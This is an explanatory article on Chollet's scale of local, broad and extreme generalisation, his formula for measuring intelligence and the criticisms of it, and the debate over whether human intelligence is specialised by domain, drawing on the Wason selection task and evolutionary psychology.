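# Broad and extreme generalisation in humans and machines, and whether human intelligence is bounded by domain

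## What local, broad and extreme generalisation mean

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those met before. Someone who learned to drive in one city can usually drive in another, and most people can also learn a card game, a piece of software or a trade that nobody prepared them for. How unfamiliar can a situation or task become before a person or machine can no longer handle it, and does that limit depend on the kind of task?

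Much of the vocabulary for discussing generalisation comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. Chollet ranked living and artificial systems by their degree of generalisation. He placed people very high on this scale, but only for tasks within human experience. Other writers think that human intelligence is a bundle of specialised abilities that only looks general, and still others think that it has no fixed boundary.

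### The degrees

At the bottom of the scale there is no generalisation at all. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible game never meets a position that its search does not already cover. Chollet takes the same view of a sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness: it will sort a list that nobody has ever typed in, but the proof settled the outcome beforehand. Generalisation in his sense requires uncertainty. (Mathematicians use the word differently: they generalise a theorem by weakening its assumptions.)

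Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new cases of a known task after many examples of it. Chollet's example is a classifier that learns from many small, labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs in new ones. The new photographs come from the same distribution as the training photographs, meaning the same source with the same mix of variation, and the training photographs cover that distribution densely.

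This can make a system very skilled. OpenAI's program Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people well below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet adds that Five could only play a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

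Broad generalisation, or flexibility, means handling unforeseen situations across a broad category of related tasks without further human help. A car that could drive itself anywhere would have it. So would a robot that could enter a kitchen chosen at random and make a cup of coffee, a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The robot would have to deal with the many places people keep coffee and the many devices they use to make it. Chollet compared this degree of generalisation to human ability in one field of activity, and in 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached it.

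Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with past experience, across domains not known in advance. Chollet gives an example in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. A person from the seventeenth century who saw a jet plane might describe it as a large, loud metal bird that does not flap its wings, drawing on their experience of other things that fly. Chollet argues that no amount of intelligence would help if the future had nothing in common with the past.

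In 2019 he gave humans, and possibly some other intelligent species, as the only examples of extreme generalisation. He calls extreme generalisation across tasks within human experience "generality", and warns that it is general only in a limited sense.

He also names universality as a theoretical addition. It extends extreme generalisation to every task that could practically be tackled in our universe, whether or not the task matters to humans. It still excludes the arbitrary, structureless problems that mathematicians can define but that would not arise in a universe with regular physical laws.

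### Known and unknown unknowns

A robust system can handle known unknowns, which are variations that its designers anticipated, while a flexible one can handle unknown unknowns, which are situations that nobody anticipated. *Deep Learning with Python* gives camera angle and lighting in pictures of pets as examples of known unknowns. The engineer cannot tell what angle the next photograph will have, but expects angles to vary and can put many of them into the training data. Giving examples of unknown unknowns is slightly self-defeating, because a hazard that an engineer has thought of is already a known unknown.

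Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrases famous in an answer at a news briefing on 12 February 2002. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) quotes that answer when discussing how to model a decision-maker's ignorance. The phrases had reached AI research before Chollet used them. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020) cites work by Dietterich from 2017 for the idea that dealing with unknown unknowns is the fundamental question of robust AI. It also explains why a classifier cannot identify unknown cases from low confidence alone. Confidence is also low for familiar classes when the available measurements contain too little information about them.

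Broad and extreme generalisation both involve unknown unknowns, but they differ in whether the family of tasks is fixed in advance. The designers of a self-driving car cannot list everything that will happen on the road, but they know the task will be driving. They can therefore give the car brakes, cameras and a map, and build in a good deal of knowledge about lanes and pedestrians. In extreme generalisation, the range of tasks is itself unknown, so the designers have no known task to build for.

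Whether a feat counts as broad or extreme generalisation depends partly on how one divides tasks into domains, and Chollet offers no rule for that. He counts "household tasks" as a single broad domain, but many people would put cooking, mending clothes and looking after a toddler in three separate domains.

### Unknown to whom

A situation can be new to a system but familiar to its developers. Chollet therefore distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which is success in situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which is success in situations new to both the system and its developers.

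Suppose an engineer trains an image classifier on one set of photographs and counts its errors on others. The count measures system-centric generalisation, which ignores whatever the engineer knew about the task and built into the design. Now suppose the engineer instead studies a sample of photographs and writes classification rules by hand. This program learns nothing, so it makes little sense to ask what it has "seen". But testing the rules on photographs the engineer never looked at measures developer-aware generalisation, which in effect treats the engineer as part of the system.

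The distinction matters most when a program's developers know the test. In the 1960s the computer scientist Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. A person who solves such puzzles shows some ability to reason about new things, but a programmer who knows the form of the puzzles can work out a method and write it as code. In that case, Chollet says, the developers are solving the test rather than the AI.

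Some tests that look harder to prepare for have the same weakness. CoinRun, a video game built for testing learning programs, presents levels that the program has not played, but the developers have the software that generates the levels and can produce as much practice material as they like. Chollet classes success at it as local generalisation. The new levels come from a known generator, so handling them is like recognising cats and dogs in new photographs.

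He thinks people do well by either standard. They adapt to new situations within a lifetime, from little experience. They also handle situations that no human faced as the species evolved, which is the nearest human equivalent of a system handling situations its developer did not anticipate.

### The comparison with human abilities

Chollet noticed that his scale resembles the way psychologists arrange mental abilities. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single factor of general intelligence, now known as the g factor, explains this correlation. Psychologists extract it by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for many correlated scores.

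The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human abilities, arranges them in three layers, with the g factor at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and specialised skills and individual test tasks at the bottom. (A rival theory, g-VPR, splits the middle layer in two.) Chollet matches extreme generalisation with the g factor, broad generalisation across a domain with a broad ability, and both local generalisation and the lack of any generalisation with skill at a particular task.

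This analogy is helpful, but it should not be relied on heavily. The g factor comes from comparing people, and it reflects the fact that some score higher than others across many kinds of test. A degree of generalisation describes what a single system can do, even if there is no other system to compare it with. Chollet himself also points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, because there would be no point in including others. A factor common to all those tests therefore cannot show whether the ability behind it extends to other tasks.

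### Cooking, from bottom to top

A cooking machine with a fixed menu receives identical ingredients in identical packs and runs a stored sequence of timings for each dish. It may cook well, but it does not generalise.

Another machine has practised making thousands of omelettes, with eggs of different sizes and pans that heat unevenly. It can make a good omelette from eggs it has never handled. This is local generalisation, because its makers knew that eggs and pans vary and trained it for that variation.

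A cook with broad generalisation could walk into a stranger's kitchen and get dinner on the table. There might be no whisk, an oven that runs hot, a vegetable the cook cannot name and a power cut halfway through. Nobody drew up a list of these troubles beforehand, though everybody knew that the job would be cooking. (If the makers of a robot cook had visited that kitchen the day before and programmed in the position of every pan, the dinner would prove a good deal less. That is the point of the developer-aware standard.)

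Extreme generalisation begins when the cook has to do something other than cook, such as fire pots in a kiln or organise the evacuation of a flooded street. Firing pots involves heat and timing, as baking does. The evacuation shares almost nothing with kitchen work except the abstract problem of getting many things done in the right order with too little time. A person can often make a decent attempt at both tasks. Universality would go further, to every task that anything in the universe could practically carry out, including those no human would want done or even recognise as a task.

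### Distance and scope

Going from the oven to the kiln took the cook further from past experience and added one task to those the cook can do. Distance from past experience is separate from width of scope, where scope means the set of tasks over which one judges a system. The word "general" combines the two, and Chollet's degrees also do so to some extent, because the step from broad to extreme raises both.

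Many writers on AI use "narrow" to describe only the range of tasks, without specifying how new a task may be. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 described narrow AI as systems that perform "particular functions", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that bats, calculators and chess programs already beat humans in "narrow domains".

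A system can have wide scope and still generalise very little. Developers could train one program on a thousand tasks, all published in advance, and it might do well on every one without facing anything unfamiliar. Chollet made this complaint about GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks that researchers used to compare models. In his view, adding more known tasks to a test of skill doesn't make it measure anything beyond skill.

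Distance can also vary while scope stays put, as an experiment by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, shows. They worked entirely within competitive programming, where contestants write programs that must pass a set of checks. They trained a small language model on 64 problems and then tested it at increasing distances from them:

- the same problem, answered in the language C++ instead of Python;
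- the same underlying problem with a completely new story around it;
- a different problem that needs the same family of algorithm;
- a recent problem with no deliberate connection to the original.

To compare training methods fairly, they picked versions of the model that each solved roughly 70 per cent of the original 64 problems. The version trained by imitating worked solutions solved 44 per cent of the problems in C++, up from 24 per cent before training. With a new story around the problem, it solved 29 per cent, the same as before training. The other version was trained by reinforcement, earning a reward whenever its program passed the checks. It solved 63 per cent in C++, 43 per cent with the new story, and 34 per cent of the unconnected problems, up from 22 per cent on the unconnected problems before training.

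Both versions faced the same range of tasks, but what one had learned generalised further. These results come from one small model and 64 problems, so the exact figures should not be relied on. The method also depends on an experimenter being able to remove a programming problem's language, story and algorithm one at a time. There is no equally tidy way to measure the distance between activities such as pottery and cooking.

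Chollet was writing about both quantities by 2017, though in different places. His May 2017 Keras Blog post, *The limitations of deep learning*, describes local and extreme generalisation but no broad degree between them. It defines extreme generalisation as adapting to situations never experienced before with little or no new data. To learn how to land a rocket on the moon, he wrote, a neural network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed within a few. His other example is a network that controls a human body in city traffic. It would have to die many thousands of times before it learned to avoid cars, and in a new city it would have to relearn most of what it had learned. Both examples concern distance and the amount of experience needed to cover it.

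In his November 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", Chollet wrote, "The intelligence of a human is specialized in the problem of being human." *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes this sentence and concedes that people are not absolutely general. But it objects that the problem a human solves is far broader than the one an octopus solves, which is why people, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon.

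In 2017, Chollet wrote in one piece that people can adapt to the radically new and in another that they are specialised. These claims are compatible because a mind may generalise far beyond its experience but only within a bounded set of tasks. His formal measure of intelligence, published in 2019, accordingly has separate terms for scope and for the difficulty of generalising. Even striking examples of people adapting quickly to something new therefore do not by themselves show that human intelligence is unbounded.

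## Chollet's view: people adapt to the new, but only within a human range of tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet begins his case for a boundary on human intelligence with a familiar comparison to physical fitness. Both are informal ideas that most people understand but nobody can reduce to a single quantity, such as age or muscle mass in the case of fitness. He uses the comparison to argue that people are both remarkably adaptable and highly specialised.

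### The comparison with physical fitness

To measure fitness rigorously, researchers might have a large group of people sprint 100 metres, run a marathon, swim, do sit-ups and throw basketballs. Some of the results would cluster, since good lungs help in several of these events, and experts would disagree about what to call the clusters. Chollet expects that all the results would also correlate with one another. Factor analysis would then produce a physical g factor, roughly matching what people usually mean by fitness.

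Chollet argues that human bodies can do things well beyond what they evolved for. In what he admits is a caricature, they evolved for running on the East African savanna, yet people climb Everest, swim across lakes, skydive and play basketball. He attributes this not to luck but to evolution, which he thinks necessarily favours adaptability in bodies as well as in minds.

But even a very fit person cannot handle every physical task. Nobody could survive unprotected on the surface of Venus, in the atmosphere of Jupiter or in interstellar space, and most of the Earth's oceans are nearly as bad. By volume, almost none of the universe suits a human body. The physical g factor would still be real, because it only describes how people differ on tasks people can do.

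Chollet thinks the mind follows the same pattern. Evolution shaped it for a few problems of survival and reproduction, and people now use it to play the piano and do linear algebra. But they plan badly more than a few years ahead, and they struggle with multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads, some route-planning problems and puzzles in four dimensions. He therefore calls people both highly specialised and capable of extreme generalisation, because they go far beyond what evolution and experience prepared them for but cover only a small part of all conceivable tasks.

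The mental g factor, too, comes only from tests that people can do. Adding a task that nobody can do would not change it, because everyone would score zero, and scores that do not vary cannot correlate with anything. The standard for a good intelligence test also comes from human life, because psychologists judge validity partly by whether a test predicts things that people value, such as success at school.

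The comparison shows that a general factor can exist without unlimited generality, but not that the mind actually has a boundary. Everyone agrees that bodies need air, but whether minds have a similar limit is the question in dispute. Astronauts also survive in space by bringing equipment, and a person with pencil and paper can multiply ten-digit numbers, so the answer depends largely on whether one judges a mind with or without its tools.

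### Why Chollet uses a human frame of reference

Chollet holds that human intelligence is broad but tied to human tasks, and so he regards general intelligence as a matter of degree within a chosen scope. On this view, researchers must choose a range of tasks and decide how well they want a system to generalise across it. If human intelligence were instead one version of a universal method, he reasons, AI research would be a search for a single solution, and copying the brain might be the quickest way to find it.

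Chollet thinks the scope should be human tasks, partly because people are bad at recognising intelligence that differs from their own. They readily see intelligence in animals that use tools but seldom in an octopus's camouflage, though it is complex and highly adaptable. Markets and biological evolution fit some widely accepted definitions of intelligence, yet few people would call either intelligent. He concludes that human-relevant tasks are, for now, the only scope anyone can meaningfully assess. He allows that other kinds of intelligence could exist and have value, and he sees no reason why a machine could not generalise better or more widely than people do.

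In *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs Chollet's benchmark, calls the human mind "our only existence proof of general intelligence" and therefore uses it as the reference point. This argument leaves out Chollet's warning that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. An existence proof also shows only that general intelligence is possible, not that it must resemble human intelligence.

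Chen (2026) objects in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that Chollet's approach is anthropocentric. Chen wants a definition under which "more intelligent" means the same thing for a person and a machine, and thinks Chollet gains precision by treating human behaviour as the right answer. Chollet accepts that his approach is anthropocentric and says a human frame is necessary. He rejects the best-known alternative, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's proposal to measure every agent on one absolute scale.

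People disagree about this partly because they want the measure for different purposes. A human frame works well for comparing how well a machine and a person learn things that people learn, but it is much less useful for comparing two machines on tasks no person could attempt.

### Core knowledge

A fair comparison between people and machines has to allow for what people already know. In Chollet's view, people acquire most of their skills after birth, so the mind is more than a collection of special-purpose programs produced by evolution. It is not a blank slate either, because people are born with priors, including assumptions about the world and about how to learn.

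Some of these priors are reflexes, such as a newborn's grasp, which Chollet considers too specific to the human body to matter here. Others govern how people learn, and may include assumptions about cause and effect. He counts these as part of intelligence itself. Still others are knowledge of what the world contains, which he wants tests to control for.

For a list of innate knowledge he turns to the theory of core knowledge, associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. He takes four systems from it:

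- Objects: things hold together as they move, do not pop in and out of existence, and affect one another only by contact.
- Agents: some objects have goals. Someone who sees one dot trailing another may assume that the first is chasing and the second is fleeing.
- Number: people can compare, add and subtract small quantities, whether they see the items or hear them.
- Space: people have a basic grasp of distance, direction, and inside and outside.

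Chollet argues that these assumptions are the source of human adaptability. Any set of observations fits countless explanations, and a learner with no assumptions has no reason to prefer one to another. He cites the no free lunch theorem in support. An infant who assumes that objects persist can look for a ball that has rolled behind a sofa. Without that assumption, the infant would have to find out separately whether balls, cats and parents still exist when they are out of sight.

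Human priors help because they are mostly true of the world people live in. If objects merged and vanished at random, a learner with these priors might do worse than one with none. Chollet says that priors determine which kinds of skill people can acquire. So when he denies that they limit human generalisation, he means that removing them would make people weaker learners.

Psychologists have not agreed on the list of systems. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, quotes a 2007 article by Spelke and Katherine Kinzler suggesting there may be a fifth, for representing social partners. If there is, a test that assumes only four systems doesn't account for the advantage people have on any puzzle where a feeling for friends and groups helps.

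Chollet concedes that the exact set of priors is uncertain. He therefore argues that designers should list all the priors their test assumes, and revise the test as psychology advances. Critics can then correct the list. He complains that ordinary intelligence tests also assume prior knowledge, but their designers never specify it.

ARC Prize gives written English as an example of what a test should leave out, because it would disadvantage people who do not know English and any AI that had not trained on a great deal of text. It would favour today's language models, which train on far more English than anyone could read.

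### Skill and intelligence

Chollet sees intelligence as the process that produces skill. He wants to control for knowledge because enough of it can take the place of intelligence. If a program beats every living chess player, we know that it plays well, but not how it came to do so. Its makers may have written a great deal of chess theory into it, or given it more practice than a person could fit into many lifetimes. ARC Prize says that unlimited priors or training data allow developers to "buy" skill.

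Chollet made the same point in tweets that the user toby quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to improvise in situations that neither evolution nor past experience has prepared you for. He said AI developers were trying to prepare their systems for everything so that the systems would never need intelligence. He called this a terrible strategy because the world is always changing and nobody can prepare for all of it. At the time, language models were still making little progress on the puzzles he had designed.

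His definition of intelligence follows from this distinction. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and the tasks' generalisation difficulty. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks nobody told them about in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

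### The formal measure

Chollet turned this definition into a formula. In his scheme, a task consists of a source of situations and a rule for scoring responses to them. In chess, the situations are positions on the board and the responses are moves.

The intelligent system writes a skill program, which responds to the situations in the evaluation. The system receives feedback during training and can revise the program then, but the program can't be changed during evaluation. Skill is the level of performance the program reaches. The assessor chooses the scope of tasks.

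The other terms in the formula are amounts of information. Chollet measures these by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list will produce them. A second string contains a lot of information about the first if a program that can use the second string to produce the first can be much shorter.

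Now take the shortest skill program that reaches the required level in the evaluation, and call it the solution. Take also the shortest program that would have done as well as possible in training. Generalisation difficulty, or GD, is the share of the solution's complexity that is still missing when one already has the training program:

GD = H(solution | training program) / H(solution)

Here H(x) means the complexity of x, and H(x | y) means the complexity of x for someone who already has y.

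For example, a learner sees 1 paired with 2, 2 with 4, and 3 with 6. The program "double the number" fits this training data perfectly. If the evaluation asks only for doubling, GD is 0. If it includes numbers over 100, which the learner must double and then reduce by seven, that program supplies only part of the solution and GD is higher. At a GD close to 1, the program would be almost no help. Chollet points out that a learner which always writes the simplest program that fits its experience can do well only where GD is 0. An intelligent learner has to prepare for situations that were not in its training.

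Priors, or P, are the share of the solution's complexity that the system's starting state explains. Only information relevant to the task counts, so knowing the kings of England does not add to a driver's priors for parking a car. Experience, or E, is the relevant new information the system receives during training, also measured as a share of the solution's complexity. Repeating an example that the system has fully absorbed does not add to E.

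The final formula uses a developer-aware version of GD, in which the system's starting state can also explain part of the solution. A simplified version for one course of training is:

contribution of a task = value × skill × GD / (P + E)

The assessor decides the value of each task. If several courses of training could lead to the required skill, Chollet weights the result for each course by the probability of that course. The system's intelligence over the scope is the average contribution of all its tasks.

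In an invented example, two learners take up the same unfamiliar card game and end up equally good at it. The value of the game and the final skill are both set to 1. Learner A has played a few other card games and watches some rounds before joining in. Learner B is a program whose makers wrote most of a winning strategy into it.

| Learner | GD | P | E | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 |
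| B | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.05 |

Someone watching them play would see no difference in skill, but A's contribution is nearly thirty times B's. Preparation lowers B's result by raising P and by leaving less of the solution unexplained, which lowers GD.

The fraction has no upper limit. Another learner with the same skill and GD as A, but with P and E of 0.01 each, would contribute 30. A lucky guess could produce a result like that, and in a small scope it would outweigh everything else in the average.

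Chollet calls priors the source of adaptability, but his formula divides by them (P). P includes anything in the starting system that shortens a description of the solution, whether it is a fact about card games or a good method of learning. The two ideas would fit together if P covered only knowledge of the task and left out the learning strategies that he regards as intelligence itself.

### Whether anyone can calculate it

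Nobody can compute algorithmic complexity in general. Proving that a program is the shortest for a given output requires knowing what every shorter program prints, and some of those may run forever without giving any sign that they will. A search can keep finding shorter programs, but it cannot establish how much shorter the shortest one is. Gurevich shows that no computable estimate is guaranteed to stay within a fixed distance of the true value.

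He also objects that GD depends on the language programs are written in, which would be a problem even if exact calculation were possible. Theorists usually treat the choice of language as harmless, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length, so changing languages can only change complexity by a limited amount. But GD is a ratio, and adding the same amount to its top and bottom can change it enormously.

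Gurevich gives a case where the numerator of generalisation difficulty (GD) is 1 and the denominator is 100, so GD is 0.01. In a second language, both complexities are a million higher, so GD is 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost 1. Changing only the language has moved the task from almost no generalisation difficulty to almost the maximum.

The second language is an extreme choice, and Gurevich accepts that an assessor could in principle fix one language with as little built-in information as possible. He still finds the formalisation unconvincing and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it. But he does not think Chollet's approach depends on it. He sees the mathematics as a source of inspiration and likes the practical project of testing how well systems learn from a few examples.

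Chollet says the formula's main value is to change how people think about and evaluate general intelligence. It encourages test designers to state the priors they assume, limit practice, and use tasks that a system's developers have not seen.

Chollet built the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) along these lines. He admitted that he had no numerical measure of their generalisation difficulty, and he planned to estimate it from how well people did. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) remarks that Chollet's formalism "plays no operative role" in ARC, whose designers made most of the puzzles by hand and set their difficulty by human performance. Hernández-Orallo argues that any scale calibrated on people or current machines soon becomes circular or saturates.

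Other researchers have looked for quantities that can serve some of the same purposes. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) had AI systems write programs by connecting ready-made components. The tasks included controlling a drone and finding and playing an online video. The researchers scored each program against a reference program, and measured a task's generalisation difficulty by its distance from its nearest neighbours in the training set.

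A computer can calculate all of this, but a new form of Gurevich's problem arises because a component can contain a process of any complexity. Flying a drone may need a long program or a single component, depending on what the library contains.

*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) is closer to Chollet's idea. It defines a task's difficulty as the amount of information that a learner's built-in assumptions must supply, beyond the training data, to solve it. That amount depends on the hypothesis space, the set of possible solutions under consideration, so an assessor still has to specify that set.

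Hernández-Orallo instead uses a measure devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A short program that runs for a very long time therefore counts as complex. He uses a language model as the machine that runs the programs, and the programs are instructions in ordinary words. Wording that is less probable under the model adds more to the measure.

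He used this method to generate sequences and gave them to twelve other language models to continue. The models tended to do worse on sequences that scored as more complex on his measure, with a rank correlation of −0.79. This is good evidence that the measure captures how hard a pattern is to find, but it does not measure how efficiently a system acquires a skill.

Hernández-Orallo also treats human culture as part of the starting point. A language model trained on text about English kings can easily continue the sequence "William I, William II, Henry I", as he intends. Chollet wanted to keep such acquired knowledge out of his tests. But although Hernández-Orallo's test is meant to avoid calibration on people, its standard of simplicity still comes from them. This gives some support to Chollet's view that a human frame of reference is hard to escape.

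### Whether learning efficiency is the right thing to measure

Chen doubts that intelligence is the same as efficient learning. Many studies find that children are better learners than adults, so on this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. Chen also asks which of two students is more intelligent: one who learns quickly but slows down after mastering 90 per cent of a subject, or one who starts slowly but learns the last 10 per cent faster.

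Chollet's formula can compare the two students at a stated level of skill, but choosing a different level could reverse the result. The formula could well rank a ten-year-old above an adult who reaches the same skill with more prior knowledge. That is a serious fault if intelligence includes accumulated knowledge, but less serious if the aim is to measure fluid intelligence, the psychologists' term for the ability to solve new problems.

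Chen also argues that the definition would put machines far above people, because machines can memorise hundreds of thousands of examples in a short time. This objection is weaker, because memorising examples can involve a lot of experience and very little generalisation, and Chollet's formula gives a low result in that case. Chen says that defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes unlimited data, but Chollet divides by experience so that a system gets less credit for skill that took more data to acquire.

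Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2010, what he thought of Chollet's definition. Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. He doubted that any model could match the broad, everyday idea of intelligence. Gurevich himself accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence is only that.

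### Who chooses the tasks

The assessor's choice of tasks can also determine which system is rated more intelligent. In the invented example, suppose learner A contributes 1.5 on a card game but only 0.1 on a scent-tracking task, while learner C contributes 0.5 on each. Across one task of each kind, A averages 0.8 and C averages 0.5. If nine tasks out of ten involve scent, A's average falls to 0.24 and C's stays at 0.5. Giving scent tasks a higher value could have a similar effect without adding more of them.

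Chollet accepts this. He says that the value of one scope over another is entirely subjective, and he does not offer his measure as an absolute ranking of minds. But because the assessor chooses the scope before calculating anything, nobody can use the formula to prove that human intelligence has a boundary. The evidence for one has to come from what people can and cannot learn to do.

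## The view that human intelligence is specialised and only seems general

Chollet calls people general in a limited sense. Many evolutionary psychologists, and more recently some AI researchers, think even this overstates how general they are. They hold that evolution equipped the mind for particular tasks, and that people overestimate its range because they seldom notice the tasks it cannot do.

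### Many special-purpose mechanisms

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby did much to establish evolutionary psychology, which tries to understand the mind's design by asking what problems it evolved to solve. In *Evolutionary Psychology* (1993), they present it as a way of thinking about any topic in psychology, from vision to social behaviour.

Tooby and Cosmides (2015) oppose what they call the Standard Social Science Model. Its central assumption, as they describe it, is that people learn and reason mostly with general-purpose mechanisms that work the same way whatever the content. A child with such a mind would use the same mechanisms to learn which berries are poisonous, how to speak and whom to trust.

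Cosmides and Tooby think a general-purpose mind would have served our ancestors badly. They had to find food, attract mates and keep track of allies, and success meant something different in each case. The rule "avoid whatever made you ill last time" works well for choosing berries but doesn't help much with choosing allies. A mechanism that relied only on what these problems have in common would have to learn everything else by trial and error, and some of those errors would be fatal.

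Natural selection would therefore favour separate mechanisms with relevant knowledge built in. Cosmides and Tooby (2013) compare them to expert systems, AI programs that apply the rules of a single field, such as diagnosing infections. Each mechanism has its own concepts and rules of inference, and becomes active when a person encounters signs of the kind of problem it evolved to solve.

This theory is known as massive modularity. According to *Reason and less*, it proposes that the mind has thousands of special-purpose modules that helped our ancestors solve problems in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Evolutionary Psychology* uses Steven Pinker's image of the mind as a Swiss Army knife and contrasts it with the all-purpose problem solver of early AI, associated with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

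If the theory is right, people could handle a very wide range of tasks without generalising far. They would cope across most of ancestral life because they had a mental mechanism for each part of it, and they might fail at a task that suited none of these mechanisms. But the mechanisms could also be useful for tasks they didn't evolve for, especially in combination, so we can't tell how widely they can be used just from knowing what they evolved for.

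*Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* recommends dropping the word "modularity" but defends the reasoning behind it. It argues that broad abstractions such as "memory" and "attention" are not enough to explain in detail how a mind could find food or manage alliances.

### The Wason selection task

The best-known experimental evidence for a specialised mind comes from a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* describes a standard version. Participants see four cards showing A, T, 4 and 7, and know that each card has a letter on one face and a number on the other. The experimenter gives them the rule that if a card has an A on one face, it has a 4 on the other. Participants must then say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule holds for these four.

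The cards to turn over are A and 7, because the rule fails only if a card has an A on one side and a number other than 4 on the other. Turning over the 4 is pointless because the rule allows any letter behind it. Only about 10 per cent of people typically choose the right pair.

Most people see that they need the first card, but they are much more likely to add the 4 than the 7. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* explains that people confuse "if A, then 4" with "if 4, then A". Even when Wason warned participants against this mistake, with examples and explanations, very few got the puzzle completely right. People with a good deal of training in logic can find it hard too.

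Now suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and each card shows a customer's drink on one side and age on the other. The two puzzles match card for card:

| Card | Letters and numbers | Drinks and ages | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "if" part is true | A | Beer | Yes |
| The "if" part is false | T | Cola | No |
| The "then" part is true | 4 | Aged 25 | No |
| The "then" part is false | 7 | Aged 16 | Yes |

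Almost everyone sees that the cola drinker and the 25-year-old don't need to be checked. *Reason and less* gives success rates of around 6 per cent for rules with arbitrary content and around 80 per cent for rules like this one, which have the structure of a social contract.

Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to a mental module for detecting cheaters, people who take a benefit without meeting its condition. Exchanging favours benefits you only if you can spot those who don't return them, so natural selection would have favoured people who were good at it. If people solved both puzzles with one general ability to reason about "if" and "then", the change from letters to drinks should affect their performance much less.

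But the two puzzles differ in more than their content. In the first, participants have to find out whether a rule is true. In the second, they take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it, which leads them straight to the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The difference in success may therefore come partly from the question and its wording.

In a related explanation, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that people choose whichever cards seem relevant to the rule as they understand it. A bare rule about A and 4 draws attention to those two cards, whereas a rule about drinking ages draws attention to beer and teenagers. They also got high success rates with rules that had nothing to do with cheating, by changing the context so that exceptions to the rule mattered. On this account, people use the same general ability to understand language in both puzzles.

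Cosmides had already tested a different objection in 1989, that social rules make people more logical. She reversed the rule, so that "if you take the benefit, you pay the cost" became "if you pay the cost, you take the benefit". The logical choice was then the person who had paid and the person who had got nothing. Most participants instead chose the person who had taken the benefit and the person who hadn't paid, which is how to catch a cheat. This is good evidence that they were not applying formal logic, but weaker evidence against Sperber and his colleagues, because anyone who understands the rule as a bargain will find cheats relevant.

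As the title of *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* indicates, language models' reasoning also depends on content, although they did not evolve by natural selection. They learned from human writing, so they may have picked up a habit that an evolved module produces in humans. But they show that a system can acquire this kind of unevenness through learning, so the unevenness alone can't establish that natural selection built it into humans.

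The failed coaching matters more than the module to the question of whether human intelligence is bounded by domain. It suggests that people don't easily carry a simple logical principle over to a new setting, even with help. But the psychologists who set the puzzle worked out the answer, so human minds can solve it. The task shows how specialised untrained reasoning can be, but it doesn't settle what people can eventually learn.

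### The circularity argument

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has defended a broader version of the specialisation view for years. At Columbia University in October 2024, he said he hated the term "artificial general intelligence" because people are highly specialised, according to Currin's (2024) *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*. By December 2025 he was calling general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

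Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026). They separate two things people mean when they call human intelligence general. One is that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that human intelligence as a whole can specialise in any given task, whether medicine, plumbing or chess.

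They think both claims are circular because people define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans are general.

Goldfeder and colleagues challenge the first claim by inviting the reader to ask an average adult to play chess like a grandmaster or write a symphony like Beethoven. These examples show that the average adult is not good at everything, but they can't show a limit on the species, because grandmasters and Beethoven are human. To show such a limit, Goldfeder and colleagues need their argument against the second claim, that people can adapt to any task. They accept that people adapt superbly, but argue that this ability covers only the kinds of task humans evolved to deal with.

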